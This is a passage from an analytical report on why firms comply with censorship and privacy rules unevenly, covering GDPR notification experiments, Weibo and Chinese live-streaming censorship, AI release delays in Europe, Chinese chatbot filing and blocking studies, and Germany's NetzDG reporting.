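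If the software costs 1.5, only the exposed firm buys it. Its strictness rises from 0.8 to 1, while the ordinary firm stays at 0.4. A researcher might credit the stricter firm's better tools, although the two firms differ only in what they have to lose. The ordinary firm could truthfully say that it didn't have the software. It would have a stronger claim that it was unable to be stricter if it couldn't have raised the money, if nobody sold what it needed, or if it didn't know that it had a problem.

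One way to separate ability from will is to give firms the means for free and see who changes. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They scanned 1.3 million German websites and found that about one in eight used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. German regulators and a court held that the GDPR required this setting, and it was easy to switch on.

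The researchers randomly assigned 4,594 site owners to receive either no message or one of several versions of a notice, with a link to a free tool for checking the site. After two months, 56.6 percent of the notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2 percent of those who received no message. So nearly half of the owners had needed information or a reminder to fix it. In a survey afterwards, 19.5 percent of the owners who replied said they hadn't known that their site used Google Analytics.

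How owners were notified mattered almost as much as whether they were notified. Only 33.9 percent fixed the fault after an email from computer scientists about privacy, compared with 76.3 percent after a letter from a university law group about legal compliance. Owners may have been more likely to open and trust a letter. But the letter also gave them a stronger reason to act, and all of the law group's reminder letters mentioned fines by mistake. An owner who ignored the email but would have obeyed the letter was able to fix the fault.

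Maass and colleagues deliberately chose a fault that owners had no reason to keep. Owners do have a reason to leave the reject button off a consent banner, because more visitors then consent and the owners collect more advertising data. Free advice would probably fix fewer of those banners, and ignorance must explain a smaller share of non-compliance wherever firms gain from the breach.

When an experiment isn't possible, a regulator can look at the firm's records. If managers turned down a request for software or staff, that would show that the firm knew about the gap and chose not to fix it. A firm that hired engineers, tested its system and still failed has a much stronger claim that it lacked the ability to comply. A firm that says it can't comply and then does so within weeks of a complaint probably could have complied earlier, unless it had to spend heavily to do so.

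## Does market position make a firm stricter or laxer?

The exposed firm in the invented example was strict, and was willing to pay more for better tools, because it would lose customers if the regulator caught it. But a firm can also lose customers by complying. People who want to argue about a scandal prefer a platform that lets them, so having many users gives a platform reasons both to obey the censor and to resist.

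### Why size can work either way

Large firms might be stricter because officials and journalists watch them more closely and because a penalty puts more of their business at risk. That would fit the largest German firms, whose privacy policies lost almost none of their readability after the GDPR. But large firms might instead be laxer, because they have more users to lose and a regulator may hesitate to close a service that millions of people rely on.

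The earlier formula can include both effects. Suppose that strictness also drives away customers, and that full strictness would cost the firm customers worth s. Its total expected cost becomes

c·x²/2 + s·x + p·D·(1 − x)

and it does best at x = (p·D − s)/c. The exposed firm, with c = 10, p = 0.2 and D = 40, chose 0.8 when strictness cost it no customers. If s is 4, it chooses 0.4, the same as the ordinary firm, and if s is 8, it makes no effort at all.

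Growth raises both D and s. A growing firm becomes stricter only if the probability of getting caught (p), multiplied by the share of customers it would then lose, is greater than the share it would lose by complying fully. A firm that its regulator can close could lose every customer. If p is 0.2, such a firm gets stricter as it grows unless full compliance would drive away more than 20 percent of its customers. If it would lose only a quarter of them by getting caught, that limit falls to 5 percent. Full compliance would drive away few customers if every competitor were just as strict.

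### Weibo's censors and their competitor

Chinese social media companies face both pressures, because the state can close them and their users can often go elsewhere. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, studied the microblogging site Sina Weibo as a principal-agent problem, in which one party hands a task to another whose interests differ from its own. The government wants sensitive posts to disappear, but it relies on Weibo's parent company, Sina, which depends on people posting and reading. Miller argues that this conflict of interest largely explains why so much criticism of the government survives on Chinese platforms. Earlier scholars had attributed it to deliberate tolerance or a lack of capacity.

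Using leaked company documents, Miller found that Sina disobeyed 16 percent of the government's directives because it worried about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. Miller also measured how well Sina's censors performed across a range of events, using censored posts retrieved from databases of hundreds of millions of Weibo posts. From this, Miller found that the fragmentation of the Chinese state worsened the conflict of interest between Sina and the government.

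The documents appear to be the ones that a former Weibo censor gave to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group. In 2016, CPJ's *The business of censorship* described several hundred pages of orders that managers wrote between April 2011 and late 2014 for each shift of a department of about 150 people. A Sina employee who dealt with the government received requests from many agencies through messaging apps and passed them on. According to the former censor, even the Ministry of Agriculture could get posts removed. Many requests named particular posts or accounts, but others were very vague summaries of what officials had said at meetings.

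In January 2013, journalists at the newspaper Southern Weekly protested that somebody had rewritten their new-year editorial to praise the Communist Party. Weibo's managers told censors to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief but to leave ordinary negative posts alone. The next day, the managers told the censors not to be stricter than Tencent. On 7 January, they asked the censors mainly to stop posts from being shared, and to hide the most extreme ones from everybody except the people who wrote them. They added, "Do not overkill." Two days later, a Beijing publisher who objected to the official line reportedly threatened to resign, and the managers wanted that news "completely killed."

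Sina therefore adjusted its strictness to the topic and was much less selective when the danger was greater. After an attack on a police station in the Xinjiang region in July 2011, managers demanded resolute censorship and warned staff that the police were watching. They had reason to worry, because the authorities had closed Fanfou, China's earliest microblogging site, for 16 months in 2009–10 after its users posted about riots in the same region.

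Sina loses activity whenever it censors, yet it still obeys five out of six orders, so it is not resisting very hard. Fear of closure probably explains most of its obedience, and competition with Tencent explains some of the exceptions. If Tencent's managers were watching Sina in the same way, each company would have waited for the other to become stricter, and both would have been laxer than the government wanted.

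Tighter control did reduce activity on Weibo, according to the former censor. In an interview excerpted in China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*, he said that original posting fell rapidly after a government crackdown in 2013. But the crackdown included arrests and a ruling that let prosecutors charge users whose false posts were reposted more than 500 times, so fear of prosecution may have deterred users more than Weibo's censorship did.

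Sina would not confirm that the documents were genuine, and they cover most but not all of the department's orders. The true rate of disobedience would be higher than 16 percent if the employee who dealt with the government quietly dropped some requests, because the logs wouldn't include them. It would be lower if some of the disobeyed orders contradicted another agency's orders, since Sina could not have obeyed both. The logs also cover only one company, up to 2014, so they can show why it sometimes resisted but not whether a smaller company would have resisted more.

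### One large platform and two smaller ones

Liu (2021), in *Impact of Market Structure on Regulatory Compliance*, compared three live-streaming platforms of different sizes, using the lists of banned words that each platform used to block chat messages. Researchers at Citizen Lab had downloaded and decrypted the lists every hour from February 2015 to August 2017. Liu picked 30 sensitive events that nobody could have predicted, such as the August 2015 explosions in Tianjin, and checked whether each platform added related keywords within a week.

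| Platform | Owner | Estimated daily visitors | Events censored within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| YY | YY Inc | 6.4 million | 16 of 30 |
| 9158 | Tian Ge | 168,000 | 7 of 30 |
| Sina Show | Tian Ge | 5,000 | 7 of 30 |

YY also added more keywords than the others and added them sooner. Sina Show tended to add most of its keywords a week later.

To explain the difference, Liu built a model in which the political cost of ignoring a censorship request rises with the number of users. Users dislike censorship, and some switch when their platform censors, so a platform that waits can pick up users from competitors that have already obeyed. In the estimates, the political cost did rise with size, but for the smallest platform, the prospect of attracting YY's users outweighed that cost.

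In Liu's simulations, closing Sina Show, the small, disobedient platform, reduced the share of users affected by censorship by 0.9 percent, and so did merging it with 9158. Users who leave a strict platform divide between the other two when there are three, but all go to the same one when there are only two, so the remaining platforms gain more by disobeying. When Liu assumed that users could not switch platforms, closing Sina Show raised the share affected by 4.4 percent and the merger raised it by 1.2 percent.

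The decline is tiny, and it depends on users switching platforms readily. The working paper assumes how readily they switch and has no data on individual users moving between platforms. In the 2025 published version, *How Allowing a Little Bit of Dissent Helps Control Social Media*, Liu concludes only that the remaining platforms "could" comply less often.

The comparison between the platforms is stronger, but it covers only one large platform, YY, and two smaller ones with the same parent company, Tian Ge. YY may have been stricter because of its managers, its staff or its relations with officials. It may also have added more keywords because it hosted more sensitive chat. Tian Ge itself wasn't small, with 28 percent of the market's revenue in 2015 against YY's 40 percent. The sample also leaves out any event that all three platforms ignored, and a count of keywords doesn't show how many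 messages each platform blocked.

Liu's and Miller's results are compatible. YY had far more visitors than its competitors and presumably attracted more official attention, so it had less to gain from holding out. Weibo was also large, but it faced a competitor that could take its users.

### Foreign firms and domestic substitutes

Weibo and YY earned their money in China and could not easily leave, but foreign firms can. Pan (2017), in *Problems of Post-Communism*, examined how domestic and foreign firms affect censorship. Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts later made a similar argument for general readers in Good Authority's *These 3 factors explain why the NBA and other companies struggle*, written during a 2019 dispute over support for protesters in Hong Kong.

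One argument is that a firm can resist a government when its users have no good domestic substitute. In most countries, a government that blocks Facebook or Google annoys people who will find a way around the block. Chinese users mostly don't bother, because they have Weibo, WeChat and Douyin. Pan writes in China Leadership Monitor that the dominance of domestic firms also lets the Chinese government remove particular posts quickly, whereas most other governments have to petition companies such as Meta and Google.

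GitHub, where programmers share code, has no substitute. China blocked it briefly in 2013, but Chinese programmers demanded access, and it has since been able to operate there. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, Pan, Roberts and a co-author estimated that more than 16 million users got around the block. Some of them then signed up for Twitter and Facebook and began reading political pages on Wikipedia. Blocking a popular service can therefore do the government more harm than tolerating it.

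Foreign firms that do have Chinese competitors do not clearly resist pressure better than domestic ones. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found more than 60,000 rules for censoring search results on eight platforms available in China, including Microsoft's Bing. It concluded that the findings cast doubt on whether non-Chinese companies resist better. Bing has also censored results outside China several times, according to ChinaFile's *Meatspace*.

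Google left China in 2010, ostensibly to protest censorship. But documents leaked in 2018 showed that it was planning a censored search engine for the country, which would have let it compete with Chinese companies there again.

A firm that gives in to political pressure in one market can face a backlash from customers in others. After the game company Blizzard suspended a professional player who had supported the Hong Kong protesters, users boycotted it. Firms also seem to enforce political rules mainly where they are being watched. In a large experiment, Pan and Roberts applied for jobs at foreign, private and state-owned employers in China and found that most did not screen applicants for their political views, partly because they wanted the best staff.

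### Staying out of the market

Google took its whole search engine out of China, but AI developers can stay out of a market one product at a time, by releasing a model in the United States and withholding it from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, measures how often this happens. The researchers collected data on 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

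Developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of the 375 releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26 and 15 percent. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 cases seem to include a model twice if it was affected in both places, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 are about 41 and 26.

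The GDPR appears to have been the main obstacle, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Image, audio and live-video features faced more obstacles than text features. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and were not due to become enforceable until after the study's data ended.

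Most of the delays had little effect on access to the best model. The UK never waited for the model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of AI systems. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model led the index, although European developers could build on it from the first day.

A large company may withhold a product that a small one would launch. A GDPR fine can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with worldwide revenue of €100 billion expects to earn €50 million from a new feature in the EU. A 2 percent chance of the maximum fine, €4 billion, costs it €80 million on average, so it withholds the feature. A start-up that expects the same €50 million and has no other income risks at most €20 million, or €400,000 on average, so it launches. The large company is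 more cautious because its maximum fine depends on its worldwide revenue, while the feature earns money only in the EU.

Withholding a product can also put pressure on the regulator. According to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers believe that American companies deliberately slow their launches to undermine the new rules. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its AI assistant reached the EU 18 months after the United States. In the same article, the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb reply that developers should make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy.

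A company that fears a fine would likely hold back its legally riskiest products until regulators explain what they will accept. GovAI's findings mostly fit this. Delays were more common for features that process images and voices, and became rarer as regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK. The UK had fewer delays than the EU despite broadly similar data protection law, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification.

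Bargaining could produce some of the same pattern, since a company would put most pressure on the regulator that troubles it most and could end a delay once it got the guidance it wanted. Public sources can't rule this out, because a bargaining company would also blame regulation. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said in an EU Tech Loop story republished by Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design AI rules. That is reasonable advice under either explanation. But if companies are bargaining, a regulator that relaxes its rules after every delay gives them a reason to delay again.

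GovAI suggests that delays also fell because the developers turned from research organisations into commercial ones with more reason to sell everywhere. Meta may have had a higher rate because it gave its Llama models away, so missing a European launch cost it little revenue, and because it had many Facebook and Instagram posts to train on. The study covers only four large developers, so it can't show whether smaller companies stay out more or less often.

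### When each prediction holds

| Service | Did users have a similar service? | What could the authorities do? | Main source of income | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo, 2011–14 | yes, Tencent's | close it | China | obeyed about five orders in six |
| Google search, 2010 | yes, Baidu | block it | abroad | left |
| Bing | yes, Baidu | block it | abroad | stayed and censored |
| GitHub, 2013 | no | block it, at a cost to Chinese programmers | abroad | kept operating after a brief block |
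| Meta's AI models in the EU | yes, from other developers | fine it or forbid the use of data | worldwide | delayed or withheld about a quarter |

Substitutes make a platform laxer because users can leave if it is too strict, but they also make it stricter because the government can block it for disobeying without angering many people. The outcome depends largely on whether the substitutes also comply. Weibo's managers didn't want to censor more strictly than Tencent, so stricter censorship by Tencent would have removed their reason to hold back. A regulator therefore gets more compliance from each firm by enforcing a rule against all the main competitors at once than by pursuing a single firm.

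A regulator's power to close firms tends to make them stricter, and affects large firms more than small ones if officials notice the large ones first. This power works best when officials use it selectively. Weibo's managers treated news from Xinjiang differently from an ordinary dispute over a newspaper, presumably because they expected a different punishment. Without the power to close firms, a regulator has to rely on fines, and a firm can weigh a fine against the users it would lose by complying.

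Income from abroad mainly makes it easier for a firm to leave a market, and the firm may lose some foreign customers if it stays and obeys a government they dislike. Google and Microsoft both earned most of their money outside China and competed there with Baidu, yet Google left while Bing stayed and censored. Their market positions allowed either choice, and their managers chose differently. Managers' choices probably also explain why China's chatbot developers block very different shares of sensitive questions, even though they all answer to one regulator that can suspend any of them.

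## Why do Chinese chatbots filed with one regulator block such different questions?

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put the same 240 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of them at least once, while Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, blocked 14. Both companies answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) under the same Interim Measures. Managers' choices may account for much of this gap, and the filing procedure gives them a lot of room to choose.

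### How a company files a chatbot

The Interim Measures specify very little procedure. Article 17 names a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and officials worked out the rest in practice. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reconstructed that practice from official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

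A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. China introduced this step in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, and companies could complete it up to ten working days after launch. Companies offering generative AI to the public must then complete a second, much harder filing before launch. This second filing generally covers all public chatbots and image generators, and some industry insiders said it extends to certain products sold only to businesses. Officials may therefore disagree with a company that believes it falls outside Article 17.

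For the second filing, the company submits a safety self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials, or agencies working for them, can question the model. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, although some may repeat this cycle for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up or which questions held them back.

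The lawyers described a procedure that kept changing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, and others said these offices only forward documents to Beijing. Two companies that filed three months apart could have faced different requirements under the same article.

The process usually takes two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model has an easier process and only registers with the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest announcement of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025 as 748 and 435.

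Subsidies probably account for some of that growth. Qian found that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. The register lists model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. A company can therefore change what its chatbot will discuss without changing its entry.

### What the regulator fixes and what the company decides

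The numerical targets come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. When Ablove and colleagues ran their tests, companies were following *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 technical document with largely the same content. The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, age discrimination and breaches of privacy.

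| What the company prepares or measures | Target |
|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | at least 10,000, updated weekly |
| Questions for testing answers | at least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | at least 500, updated monthly |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
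| Refusals of questions it should answer | at most 5% of a sample of 300 |

The standard is only a recommendation, but officials often ask for more than it does. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise cites NetEase, which sells compliance services and advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to have their chatbots refuse 97 percent of the forbidden ones. Developers may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but they nearly always run them themselves.

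These targets set quantities but leave most of the content to each company. A company needs at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, such as harming the national image, but it chooses the words. It also writes the test questions and scores its own model on them. If two companies disagree about a disputed historical event, one may put questions about it on its list to refuse while the other puts them on its list to answer, and each trains its model accordingly. Both can score 95 percent, because the score measures only how well a model follows its own company's lists. Officials can object to either list and also ask their own questions, which they don't publish.

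A company can't safely refuse every political question, because the questions its model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. This requirement partly offsets the incentive to over-comply that Article 14 of the Measures creates. How much it does so depends on whether officials care as much about unnecessary refusals as about forbidden answers.

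The 90 percent target applies to the model's unfiltered answers. A model could therefore meet it even if 100 of the 1,000 sampled answers contained something forbidden, which gives companies a strong reason to add filters. Each company decides where to put them and how sensitive to make them.

Even after launch, Article 19 requires a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request. The CAC also runs campaigns, including one from April to July 2025 against the abuse of AI technology. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes that campaign using the regulator's own reports. In Beijing, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote rules for collecting web pages, while 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the software they use to block political and pornographic material.

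The first stage of another campaign, in 2026, dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). About 2,200 services and applications were on the CAC's two lists by the end of October, so most of those products can't have been on either. The campaigns presumably reminded companies already on the lists that filing does not end scrutiny. No study in this report compares what chatbots blocked before and after either campaign.

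### Five services and 240 questions

Ablove and colleagues wrote 80 questions with the help of three experts on information control in China, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. A program entered every question five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, each time in a new chat with web search on. The researchers also recorded the traffic between the browser and the service, which let them see at what stage a block occurred.

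| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Share of all 1,200 tests blocked | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | 42% | during the answer |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | 32% | during the answer |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | 19% | during the answer |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | about 19% | on receiving the question |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | at most 6% | on receiving the question |

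The first column of numbers overstates the differences between some services because it counts a question as blocked if it was blocked even once. This makes erratic filters look stricter than consistent ones that block the same share of tests. A filter that stops a question one time in five has a 67 percent chance of stopping it at least once in five attempts, and the question then counts the same as one that is blocked every time. DeepSeek blocked 88 questions at least once and Qwen blocked 62, yet each blocked about 19 percent of all tests.

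The services can block a question at up to four stages. They may reject it as soon as it arrives. Baidu's service sometimes stops after planning a web search but before returning any results. Baidu, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes stop after the search, just before the answer begins. Every service can also stop during the answer, and a user may see half a reply replaced by an error message or an invitation to change the subject.

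Four of the services blocked a question on arrival either in all five runs or in none. Baidu blocked on arrival only once in the experiment. Blocks during the answer were much less consistent. Services blocked 349 questions at that stage at least once, but only 29 in all five runs. A model words its answer differently each time, so the filter may block one version and not the next. DeepSeek regularly cut off its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", which included Xi Jinping's name.

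Web search probably explains part of the pattern. DeepSeek answered 88 percent of questions when it didn't search but only 22 percent when it did, and Kimi's figures were 91 and 67 percent. A search may bring forbidden material into the answer, or a service may search more often when a question is more political. Searching doesn't have to lead to blocking, since Qwen searched almost every time and still answered 95 percent of the questions that got past its first filter.

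A service with a low count may still be strict, because Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters outside the model. If the model itself declines to answer or gives the official position, the question counts as unblocked. Doubao's count of 14 could mean that ByteDance allows more, or that it trained its model so thoroughly that the filters had little left to block.

The researchers also worked from outside mainland China. They found the same kinds of blocking in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but the Measures protect the mainland public, and the companies may treat mainland users differently. The percentages don't show how often the chatbots block ordinary conversations, because the experts picked questions likely to trigger censorship.

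### Refusals that come back as text

Pan and Xu came closer to measuring what a model will say by asking four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They used the models' programming interfaces and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations for nearly every model. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it had no more than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This test agreed with human and AI judges more than 90 percent of the time.

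| Model | Year tested | Questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% |

With so many repetitions, chance can't explain gaps this large. But chatbots can also withhold information without refusing to answer. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan, which refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong. Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main fact. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. An invented biography avoids one forbidden subject but still breaches the Measures, because Article 4 also prohibits fake information.

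Pan and Xu tested whether the Chinese models refused more questions because they were less capable or had different training data. If so, they should also refuse harmless questions. The researchers looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, on topics that China lets people discuss, such as regulations and historical events, and confirmed on Baidu's search engine that information on these topics was available in China. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap between them and the American models shrank. Asking in English instead of Chinese also made much less difference than the model's country of origin. Training data and general ability therefore can't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models. Neither check addresses the gap between BaiChuan and ChatGLM.

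The ChatGLM version came out before the Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less than the three Chinese models that followed. American models changed little over the same period. But ChatGLM is one model from one developer, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may explain its openness. China's older rules on online content also already applied to its developer. The comparison makes it more likely that the Measures raised refusals in general, but it can't show that they caused the differences between companies.

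### DeepSeek and Qwen, on the web and as downloads

DeepSeek and Alibaba both offer chatbots on their own websites and also publish models that anyone can download. A company can add filters to the chatbot on its website, but a downloaded model runs on someone else's computer and comes with only the restrictions the developer trained into it. Ablove and colleagues note that the filters they found in the hosted services are absent from the open-source versions.

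In the hosted versions the two companies reached almost the same overall rate of blocking by different methods.

| March 2025 tests | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on receiving the question | at most 38% | 74% |
| Blocks during the answer | 62% | 26% |
| Questions blocked at least once in English (of 80) | 28 | 16 |
| Questions blocked at least once in simplified Chinese (of 80) | 30 | 24 |
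| Searched the web when the question got through | about 15% | 98% |

Qwen consistently blocked a smaller set of questions, while DeepSeek blocked a wider set some of the time. Which is stricter depends on whether one counts blocked questions or blocked attempts. Qwen was not always more lenient in English than in Chinese. It blocked two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty on arrival, but usually answered both in Chinese. Its Chinese answers may have kept to the official position and so not triggered the filters.

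Pan and Xu's figure of 36 percent is the closest thing here to a test of DeepSeek without its website, because they sent their questions through the programming interface. That interface still runs on the company's servers, so the figure may include some filtering, and Pan and Xu warn that the public website may block more. In another study, DeepSeek's website blocked 37 percent of questions at least once, but the two studies used different questions and counted different things. A clean comparison would require putting the same questions to the website and to a downloaded copy.

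When a model can be downloaded, the company with the legal duty may also be different from the developer. A Chinese firm that installs DeepSeek's model and offers it to the public becomes a provider itself and has to add whatever safeguards it thinks the rules require. Foreign firms that build on such a model inherit its training without the filters. Pan and Xu mention similar concerns about GeoGPT, a tool for geologists built on Qwen.

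### Which explanations fit?

Chinese chatbots' refusal rates would probably differ somewhat even without the Measures. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test of ten models, nearly all American, by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests to write political criticism. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer protesting against Xi Jinping, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three. Developers with no duty to the CAC therefore set different limits, and limits differed even between two models from the same developer. But writing a protest flyer is a more contentious request than stating a fact. On Pan and Xu's mostly factual questions, the American models' refusal rates were within three percentage points of each other,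 while the Chinese models' rates were 50 points apart.

If companies interpret the law differently, they should agree where its meaning is plain and disagree where it is vague. The data partly fit this prediction. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all refused, as soon as they received the question, to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 or what "May 35th", a coded reference to the same events, means. They did so in both forms of Chinese. They diverged on much of the rest, as game companies did in their lists of banned words. But differing interpretations don't explain every difference, because no plausible reading of the law forbids a chatbot to name the country's leader. DeepSeek's blocks on that question look more like the result of a filter that reacts to a name regardless of context.

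Blunt filters suggest a lack of technical capacity. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A company with better software could block less without taking more risk. But capacity doesn't explain why Baidu was the strictest, since it has censored search results for many years. Ignorance of the rules is also an unlikely explanation. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all helped draft the national standard, which the authorities issued six weeks after the tests, yet their services had blocked 186, 62 and 88 questions respectively.

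The number of blocked questions doesn't follow company size either. Three of the five services belong to large, established companies and blocked 186, 62 and 14 questions, while the two from younger companies blocked 117 and 88. Users can switch easily between all five, so competition should push each of them towards leniency, as competition from Tencent did with Weibo. Market position could still matter in ways neither study measured, such as through a company's dependence on officials for other business. Researchers don't have internal logs from any chatbot company comparable to those from Weibo.

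Differences in enforcement between provincial offices may explain some of the variation, but they can't explain the widest gaps. Baidu, Moonshot and ByteDance all have their headquarters in Beijing and presumably file through the same office, yet their counts range from 14 to 186. The developers of BaiChuan, Ernie Bot and ChatGLM are also in Beijing, and their refusal rates range from 10 to 60 percent. The lawyers' accounts suggest, however, that the same office treated companies differently. A company that went through four rounds of testing would probably end up with stricter filters than one that went through two, even if both started with the same attitude to risk.

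Risk appetite remains a possible explanation, mostly because nobody has measured it. If it were a lasting trait, a company's ranking should stay similar from one study to the next, but Baidu's changed. Its Ernie Bot refused slightly less often than DeepSeek in Pan and Xu's tests, while its chatbot blocked more than twice as many questions as DeepSeek in Ablove's. The products, years and measures all differ, so this is weak evidence against a lasting trait, but it is a better reason not to call Baidu cautious based on one count.

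### A study that could separate them

Comparing the 955 registered applications could help explain the differences, because many of them run on a model that another company filed. If several firms offer the same version of DeepSeek but block different questions, the difference must come from the filters and instructions each firm added, not from the model's training. Services from a single firm can also be compared. Alibaba runs AI services in shopping, food delivery and office software, and similar blocking across all of them would point to a company-wide policy.

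To find where the differences arise, researchers would need to put the same list of questions, including harmless ones, to several dozen services every week from inside mainland China. They would have to record each model's version themselves, since the register omits it, and run downloaded copies of the models to separate the effects of training from those of filters. To find out why the differences arise, they would also need a change that reaches some companies before others for reasons unrelated to how their chatbots behave.

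The CAC could create such a change by inspecting companies in random order. If enforcement signals matter, the chatbots of inspected companies should change more than those of companies still waiting. Giving half of the companies an official list of questions that a chatbot should answer would test interpretation, and giving half of them a good free filter would test capacity, much as the notices to German website owners did. If neither the list nor the filter narrowed the gaps, risk appetite and market position would be more likely explanations.

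Without the CAC's help, the next best option is to compare a province that raises its pass marks with provinces that don't. But officials may raise the marks because local chatbots have embarrassed them, and those chatbots would probably have become stricter anyway. So researchers would have to show that chatbots in the different provinces had been changing at the same pace before the marks went up.

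## Why do vague reporting duties produce such different reports?

Researchers had to test Chinese chatbots themselves because the companies don't publish what they block. Other laws require firms to count blocking decisions and publish the totals. Those totals are hard to compare because a firm that chooses what to count can change its total without changing its conduct.

### 886 complaints or 265,000

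Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018. It required social networks with more than two million German users to act on complaints about 22 existing offences, such as incitement to hatred and insult. A network had to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and usually had seven days for other illegal posts. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report on them every six months. The maximum fine for a company was €50 million.

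The law was precise about deadlines but vague about complaints. It required an "easily recognisable, directly accessible and permanently available" way to submit them. Heldt (2019) points out in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* that the lawmakers' explanatory memorandum gave little more detail about the design, so each platform built its own.

For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported 886 complaints, YouTube about 215,000 and Twitter about 265,000, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). YouTube and Twitter had added the NetzDG complaint to their existing reporting tools beside each post. Facebook kept its existing tool for breaches of its own Community Standards and put the NetzDG form on a separate page in its Help Center.

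According to Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2018* (2018), the form also asked for contact details, links to the posts, the sections of the criminal code they allegedly broke, the illegal statements, the reasons why they were illegal, and an electronic signature. If someone reported a threat by clicking the link beside the post, Facebook did not count that as a complaint under the German law.

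Facebook also applied its own rules first to posts reported under NetzDG. Staff checked each post against the Community Standards and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. Only the remaining posts went to a legal team, which could block them in Germany. Facebook's report counted both the deletions and the blocks, so this order of review did not lower its NetzDG total. The total was lower because Facebook treated every complaint made through its ordinary tool as a matter for its own rules.

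A reader would not have noticed the problem from the removal rates. Facebook removed 21 percent of the 1,704 posts covered by its 886 reports. YouTube's removals came to about 27 percent of its complaints and Twitter's to about 11 percent. Facebook's rate falls between the other two, even though it comes from a tiny and unusual group of complaints by people who had found and completed the form.

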